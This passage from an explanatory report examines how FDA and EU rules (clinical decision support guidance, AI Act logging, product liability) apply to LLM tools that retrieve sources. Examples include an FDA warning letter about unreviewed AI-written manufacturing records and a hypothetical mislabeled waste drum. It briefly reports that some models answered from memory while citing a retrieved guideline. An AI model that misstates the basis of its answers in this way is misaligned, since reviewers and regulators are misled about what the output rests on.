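The third row is the hardest for an LLM. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data behind the software represent their own patients, but a company that builds on another firm's LLM rarely knows what text the model learned from. The company could test the finished tool on clinical cases and publish the results. It could also argue that the basis for each recommendation is the guideline the software retrieved, with its date or version, rather than the training text.

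That argument fails for a fallback answer, which has no source to review. FDA applies a similar standard to software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings with a recommended diagnosis. It will not enforce the device rules against such software unless the diagnosis draws on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The argument is also weak if the model answers from memory and merely cites the guideline, as some models did in the experiments with altered passages.

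Software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption, even with a perfect trace, because FDA considers it unlikely that a professional in a hurry will have time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. Law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

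Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. FDA names AI techniques as one kind of method a developer might have to describe, but none of its examples mentions a language model. A narrow tool could probably qualify if it retrieved and showed guideline passages, reported missing inputs, and declined to answer when the search failed, and if its developer also published validation results. A general chatbot that often answers from memory probably could not qualify.

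### A cancer tool that passes and a depression tool that fails

Two of the FDA's example tools are almost identical, which makes the boundary easy to see. Both rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Both identify their inputs and intended users, and neither is for urgent decisions.

| What the professional can see | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
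|---|---|---|
| Reports of the studies | Full reports identified, with a note on each study's strength | No full reports |
| Studies closest to this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the official labeling | Shown | Not shown |
| Status under the fourth criterion | Passes | Fails, so it is a device |

The depression tool fails because a psychiatrist could not reconstruct why it ranked one treatment above another. FDA does not suggest that the tool is less accurate. A good retrieval trace contains most of the missing information, since it lists the studies the search returned and how closely each one matched. For waste, the equivalent is a record of which fact about a particular drum met which condition in the list. A general statement that the tool "uses the EU List of Waste" would not let the employee reconstruct why the tool classified that drum as it did.

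In another example, a developer trained a tool on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The tool fails partly because the professional can't tell which variables most influenced its recommendation. For an LLM, a trace can't show this, and finding out would take the same altered-input tests that measure faithfulness.

### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI output that nobody had reviewed. FDA investigators inspected its facility in October 2025. According to FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told them that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

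FDA objected that the firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of a section on the duties of a drugmaker's quality control unit. Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. The owner replied that she did not know of this requirement because, in FDA's paraphrase, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

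FDA addressed its April 2, 2026 letter to the owner and held her responsible. It did not blame the AI's supplier in the letter, and the public version does not include the supplier's name. FDA wrote that the manufacturer is responsible for its drugs whatever agreements it has with contractors. EPA takes a similar approach to a waste generator that hires a consultant. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations".

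The letter is weak evidence about AI in well-run companies. Investigators also found insects and filth in the facility, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It had marketed two unapproved products with claims that they relieved shingles and genital herpes. The letter does not identify a false statement in any particular AI-written document. *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (NutraIngredients, 2026) reports that this was FDA's fourth warning letter to mention AI. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney says the letter does not mean the agency is against AI.

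A retrieval trace might not have helped Purolea, because the critical error was an omission. If nobody asked about process validation and the agent never searched for it, the trace would contain nothing about it, and a reviewer could check every listed source without finding a problem. To notice the gap, the reviewer needs a list of requirements from outside the AI system. For the drum of paint, that list would include the exclusions, the listed wastes and each hazardous property, with a result or "not checked" beside every item.

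In the same letter, FDA faulted Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates for ingredient quality without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Drugmakers may use such certificates for some purposes if they check the supplier at appropriate intervals and still test each ingredient's identity themselves. A company might want to take this less demanding approach with an LLM, testing it periodically and quickly checking each label. However, FDA's wording calls for a person to clear all AI output in drug manufacturing.

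### How often companies skip the review

Many other firms may, like Purolea, be using AI output without checking it. In October 2026 Enhesa, a regulatory intelligence firm, published a survey of 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and environment, health and safety. All worked at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees, according to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026). Forty percent said that their teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. The most common reasons were speed and efficiency (47 percent), trust in the tool's accuracy (42 percent) and urgent deadlines (34 percent), according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026).

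Catugal (2026) reports in *Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks* that 91 percent of the respondents considered source citations critical before acting on AI output, and 88 percent wanted a full audit trail. Only 32 percent were very confident that their team could defend the logic of an AI-driven decision.

In the headline finding, 37 percent of teams that skipped verification entirely reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13 percent of the others. In another comparison, 7 percent of teams that rarely or never skipped expert review reported a fine, compared with 27 percent of everyone else. Since 21 percent of all teams reported fines, the teams that rarely or never skipped review must have made up about 30 percent of the sample, or roughly 80 teams. A 20-point gap between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't mean skipping review caused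 the fines.

In the same survey, 82 percent of teams that had entered sensitive material into personal AI tools reported a bad outcome from unverified or incorrect AI output, compared with 9 percent of teams that had not. Typing a paint recipe into a personal chatbot is a security risk, but it doesn't by itself cause an incorrect filing or a missed deadline. More likely, some companies are careless in several ways at once, or some respondents are more willing to admit problems. Either could also produce much of the gap in fines.

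Enhesa has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises expert-guided AI for regulatory intelligence in its product description on G2, a software review site, and its chief executive told Catugal that the data support combining AI with expert counsel. All the answers are self-reported, and Catugal does not explain how Enhesa recruited the respondents.

Surveys also differ on how far companies have automated compliance work. Enhesa found that 76 percent of teams use AI across the whole compliance function or let it run at least one core task autonomously. *AI in EHS*, from the competing vendor 3E, reports automated compliance monitoring across jurisdictions at fewer than 5 percent of organizations. The two vendors asked different questions, so both figures may be right. The 40 percent figure suggests that skipping review is common at large companies, but it should not be treated as a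 precise rate.

### Whether people use the evidence, and whether it helps

People do open the sources in some experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Warren and colleagues in which participants saw a factual claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. Everyone could open two passages of evidence. Sixty-four percent opened both passages for every claim, and only three participants never opened any. Participants relied on the evidence more than on any other information. The two types of explanation did not differ significantly in how useful participants found them.

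This is encouraging, but participants had been asked to check claims, and each claim had only two passages. Even so, 36 percent left at least one passage unopened. An employee with 40 drums to label before the truck arrives has more reason to skip the reading. People can also open a passage without noticing that it contradicts the answer.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people judged AI-generated answers when given the source PDF, the retrieved passages, or an explanation from an LLM. Both the passages and the explanations made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy, but participants given the explanations missed more of the AI's errors.

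Overall accuracy can stay the same while more errors get through, because people who accept more answers also accept more of the right ones. In this invented example, reviewers check 100 "not hazardous" labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| What reviewers see | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels caught | Correct decisions | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 70 | 14 | 84 | 6 |
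| LLM explanation | 76 | 8 | 84 | 12 |

At the costs in the 1,000-drum example, the six additional missed hazards would cost $300,000, while avoiding six false alarms would save $3,000. A company that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would see no difference between the two displays.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* explains the result by distinguishing automation that gathers information, which usually helps, from automation that recommends a decision, which makes people less likely to notice errors. A retrieval trace belongs mostly to the first kind and a model's explanation to the second. The advantage of passages may not extend to complicated answers, though. Participants with either aid were somewhat less accurate than those with the PDF on lists and summaries that combined several pieces of information. A "not hazardous" label also combines information, because it depends on ruling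 out many properties, so reviewers should have the whole data sheet available.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites work on "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance but did not make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. That is a disappointing result for most tasks, but the extra caution may still be worthwhile for "not hazardous" labels.

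### Designing a trace for the reviewer

An auditor may need the complete trace, but the person who approves the label needs a short version of it. FDA recommends presenting the information most relevant to the decision first, avoiding overload and making further detail available. A first screen for a European workshop's drum of latex paint might contain five lines, in this order:

| Line | Invented entry |
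|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No record of whether workers emptied brush cleaner into the drum |
| Deciding fact | Data sheet, version 3: water-based, with every listed ingredient below its limit |
| Evidence against | Data sheet, version 2, lists a solvent that version 3 omits |
| Rule | Wording of 08 01 11* and 08 01 12, from the edition in force |
| Proposed code | 08 01 12, once somebody has filled the gap in the first line |

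The missing evidence comes first because it can prevent the label from being assigned. In a list of 30 retrieved items, the reviewer would have to notice that something was absent, which is much harder than reading a line about it. The proposed code comes last so that the reviewer sees the facts before the answer. Nobody has tested this exact layout, and research on cognitive forcing suggests that the order will make reviewers more cautious without improving their judgment.

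If an LLM summarizes the trace in its own words, the reviewer is again reading an explanation instead of the trace. Ordinary software can produce the summary by copying passages word for word and comparing the trace with a fixed checklist to find gaps. An LLM could still suggest which passage decides the case, as long as the reviewer sees that passage and can open the complete document.

FDA notes that developers may need usability testing to check whether their design lets professionals review the basis. A waste company could run such a test by adding labels it knows are wrong to the review queue and removing them before anyone labels a drum. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors and did equally well on real ones, they would catch about 15 of System A's 25 missed hazards, and the other 10 would still leave the workshop as harmless waste. Running the test on quiet and busy days would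 also show how many labels one person can review properly.

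## EU law on AI logging and liability for defective software

The EU's AI Act does not appear to require a retrieval trace for a typical tool that chooses waste codes or emission factors. Its logging rules cover only "high-risk" AI systems, which rarely include such tools, and do not specify most of what a log must contain. Product liability law gives a software vendor a stronger reason to keep traces. Under rules that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, a court can order a vendor to disclose evidence about its software, and must presume that the software was defective if the vendor does not comply.

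*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and rewrote the definition of "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk. It did not change the articles on logging, information for users, human oversight or the explanation of decisions.

### What a high-risk system must log

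The AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a workshop buys a classification tool, the vendor is the provider and the workshop is the deployer, but a workshop that builds and uses its own tool is both.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits its purpose. The article doesn't list the events, but they must be relevant to three aims: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

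The AI Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The log must contain at least four items. The second column of the table gives the nearest equivalents for a model classifying a drum of waste paint.

| Required for biometric identification | Nearest equivalent for the drum |
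|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Time of the question and the answer |
| Reference database that the system checked | Edition of the List of Waste and collection of data sheets |
| Input data that led to a match | Description of the drum, if the search found an entry |
| People who verified the result | Employee who approved the code |

Lawmakers were therefore able to specify a database, and they did so for one kind of system. Even this list falls short of a retrieval trace, because it omits the other candidates the search returned and covers the input only when there was a match. In waste classification, failed searches matter at least as much as matches, because the holder has to show that it looked for the likely hazardous substances.

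The provider of a high-risk RAG system could read Article 12 narrowly and log only times, software versions and errors. An inspector could reply that the system's main danger is an answer based on a missing or outdated source, so retrieval results are events relevant to identifying a risk. The inspector's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the provider could fairly point out that the article never mentions retrieval.

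### Keeping the logs and explaining the output

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the rule as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may change them. Six months would be far too short for waste labels, which can matter in an inspection or prosecution years later.

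If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the workshop may have no logs "under their control", and so none to keep. It would need a contract that gives it copies of the logs.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for deployers to give the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it unsafe. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A retrieval trace would be an obvious way to provide this information, but the provider could choose another.

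Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* summarizes Article 14 as requiring a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. FDA's condition for decision support software is similar, but the EU duty applies to systems that are already high-risk, and meeting it does not exempt them from regulation.

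Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, which would come close to a trace.

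A waste label would seldom give anyone the right to an explanation under Article 86, because it is a decision about a drum rather than a person. The right also excludes AI in critical infrastructure, the high-risk category closest to waste management. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. But the rule that makes systems high-risk does not yet apply, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

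### Is a waste-code tool high-risk?

The marked-up text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, if an outside body must also assess the product before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

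The best argument that a waste-code tool is high-risk starts from the new definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Software used solely for the non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency does not qualify, but the amendment adds an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that labels flammable paint as harmless can cause a fire, so a vendor cannot avoid the definition simply by calling its product office software.

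This argument shows at most that the tool is a safety component. The tool must also belong to a product that needs outside assessment, or to an area on the Annex III list. Stand-alone software that proposes a waste code for a drum meets neither condition. The infrastructure entry in Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but doesn't mention waste.

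An AI camera that stops a waste-sorting machine when it detects a gas canister could be a safety component of machinery. But in July, lawmakers moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's logging rules do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

The other is a tool at a waste incinerator that supplies heating to a city. If the tool keeps explosive waste out of the furnace, its vendor would have trouble denying that it protects the heating supply. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical integrity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. A tool that only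 fills in the code on the incinerator's paperwork is much less like this example. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway".

The incinerator's vendor might also rely on an exception for Annex III systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk. It would have to write down its reasons before selling the tool, show them to the authorities on request, and register the tool in an EU database. A vendor whose tool is outside Annex III has none of these duties, although a short memo would be sensible.

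An emission-factor tool is an easier case because its mistakes distort a carbon footprint calculation but don't normally endanger anyone, and no Annex III category covers carbon accounting.

The official guidance is not settled. The act set a deadline of February 2, 2026 for guidelines with practical examples, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) appeared only in May, before lawmakers had adopted the new definition. A stand-alone waste-code tool is still very unlikely to be high-risk, because it is unlikely to meet the other conditions, which the amendment did not change.

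Whatever an AI system's risk class, its providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they needn't guarantee any particular level. For a workshop, teaching employees to read a trace would be a good use of this training.

### New dates and unfinished standards

Article 12 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Lawmakers said the delay was due to the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement authorities.

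A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the law. Two standards on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, provides a common model for describing logged events. A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. The catalog entry for ISO/IEC (2025) gave June 14, 2027 as the publication date, less than six months before the first deadline. Until both standards are final, the provider of a high-risk RAG system can't be sure how much of the retrieval it will have to record.

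Many high-risk systems will be temporarily exempt from the rules. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption may not last for an LLM tool, because vendors often replace the underlying model. The amendment does not settle whether such a replacement is a significant design change, but it could easily be one if the new model assigns different codes.

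### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly defines software as a product, so the maker of a defective waste-code tool can be liable in the same way as the maker of a defective physical product. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was negligent.

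The new rules cover products that enter the market or come into use after December 8, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Because the new law is a directive, people will bring claims under national laws, which countries may pass late, as most did with the directive on environmental crime.

Only individuals can claim, although others can act for them or take over their rights. Claims can cover only the types of harm listed in the law. The examples below assume that a wrong label or emission factor caused the loss.

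| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's burns | Yes | Personal injury |
| Trauma that a doctor diagnoses after the fire | Yes | Medically recognized psychological harm |
| A neighbor's family car | Yes | Private property |
| The workshop's storage building | No | Property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| A fine for illegal waste shipment | No | Not a listed harm |
| Penalties for too few carbon certificates | No | Not a listed harm |

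A company fined because of bad software therefore has to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law. The directive will hardly ever matter for emission-factor tools, since their errors cost companies money and don't injure people.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A single wrong label doesn't settle this, because the court considers all the circumstances, including how the vendor presented the tool, how people could be expected to use it, and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If a vendor advertises "never miss a hazardous drum", a court may hold it to the expectations this raises. Instructions that require an employee to check every code help the vendor, but perhaps not much. Enhesa's survey suggests that many teams skip such checks, so a court could regard unchecked use as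 foreseeable.

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that are still within the maker's control. Suppose the official list of battery-waste codes changed, the vendor of an online tool left the old codes in its database, and a mislabeled battery caught fire. The vendor could not escape liability by proving that the tool was correct on the day of sale. In most countries a vendor may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about invented codes and ignored evidence, because researchers have documented both problems for years.

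### What a court can order the vendor to disclose

Chambers' *Defective by design* notes that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them, which has long made such claims difficult. Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut the presumption.

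A stored retrieval trace for the drum would be relevant evidence. A vendor could object that it contains trade secrets, but the court can protect confidentiality during the case, for example by restricting who sees the trace. The court can also order a party to present evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is reasonable, so a vendor that hands over thousands of lines of database queries may have to explain them.

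This presumption may not apply to a vendor that never recorded a trace, because the vendor has nothing to disclose. That seems to reward poor record-keeping, but another rule reduces the advantage. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. An injured worker has a good argument that proof is excessively difficult if there are no records of what the LLM did.

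A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a claimant could argue that logging is such a requirement for high-risk systems, so missing logs could also hurt the provider in this way. This argument isn't available against an ordinary waste-code tool that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

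### One mislabeled drum and three companies

In a hypothetical case, a vendor releases a waste-code tool in January 2027, built on another company's LLM. In March, an employee at a European workshop describes a drum of waste oil-based paint with a flash point of 30°C. The tool proposes 08 01 12, the code for non-hazardous paint waste, and the employee accepts it. A carrier takes the drum to a plant for non-hazardous waste, where a worker cuts it open with a grinder. The vapor ignites and burns her.

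The workshop is still responsible for the classification under waste law and can be penalised if it is wrong. The worker may also sue the workshop under national law, for instance for negligence. The workshop is not normally liable under the new directive, because it only used the product. But it can be liable if it developed the tool for its own use, because the directive then treats it as a manufacturer.

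The vendor is the most obvious party for the worker to sue under the directive. It is liable if the tool was defective, even if the fault was in the LLM, as long as the vendor chose to build the LLM into the tool. A disclaimer in the vendor's contract with the workshop does not affect the worker's claim.

The LLM's developer is liable to the worker only if the model was defective and made the tool defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect is due to the tool's design or to the vendor's instructions. A general-purpose model that sometimes misreads a data sheet may not be defective, particularly if its developer warned customers to check its output. If the court finds both companies liable, the worker can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves.

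The trace can change the position of all three companies. The rows below are alternative findings about the same drum.

| What the trace shows | Workshop | Vendor | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found no data sheet, but the tool gave a code | Harms it if it could have supplied the sheet | Harms it, because the tool guessed | Mostly helps |
| The search found the sheet, but software dropped it before the model read it | Helps somewhat | Harms it badly | Helps |
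| The model received the flash point, and the tool gave 08 01 12 without a warning | Helps somewhat, unless the employee had the sheet | Harms it | Harms it |
| The tool displayed a warning about the flash point, and the employee accepted 08 01 12 | Harms it badly | Helps, but may not clear it | Little effect |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because in both the system retrieved a warning that was then ignored. In the third row, the software failed to act on the flash point, and in the fourth, a person saw it and went ahead. A trace that records only the retrieved text and the final code would look the same for both. To tell them apart, the trace must also record what the screen displayed and what the employee did next. Both the vendor and the workshop have an interest in this record, since without it each can blame the other.

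The vendor might still be liable in the case described in the fourth row. If the court finds the tool defective because it proposed 08 01 12 beside a flash point of 30°C, the employee's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the injured worker. The vendor would have to seek a contribution from the workshop under national law. The result could differ if the injured worker had approved the label, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was also at fault.

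The trace's faithfulness matters less to the worker than to the companies. She doesn't need to know whether the model overlooked the data sheet or read it but answered from memory, because the vendor is liable for the whole product. That distinction matters when the vendor and the developer divide the compensation between them. An expert could investigate it with an altered-input test, but only if the trace identifies the exact model version and the developer still has it.

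### Whether a vendor should keep its traces

Recording and disclosing traces can reduce what a vendor pays in damages, even when some of the traces help claimants. Suppose ten people each claim €200,000, and the traces would prove a defect in four cases and clear the tool in six. A vendor that disclosed them would pay €800,000. If it withheld them and could not rebut the presumption of a defect or break the causal link, it would pay €2 million. If it had never recorded any traces, it would pay more than €800,000 only if more than four claimants could prove a defect or persuade the court to presume one.

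The figures are invented, and a vendor with a very bad tool might do better without records. If the tool is reasonably good, the traces are likely to be the best evidence that it worked. They also reveal faults early enough to repair them, which should reduce the number of claims.

A vendor that keeps traces for this reason should keep them much longer than six months. An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, as it can be after exposure to solvents. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, so the trace should identify the software version and its release date.

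The workshop can't rely on these disclosure rules for its own defense. They let claimants and defendants obtain evidence from each other. If the worker sues only the vendor, the workshop is not a party to the case, and it may have trouble getting the trace when a waste inspector asks how it chose the code. It should secure a right to a complete copy of the trace when it buys the tool.
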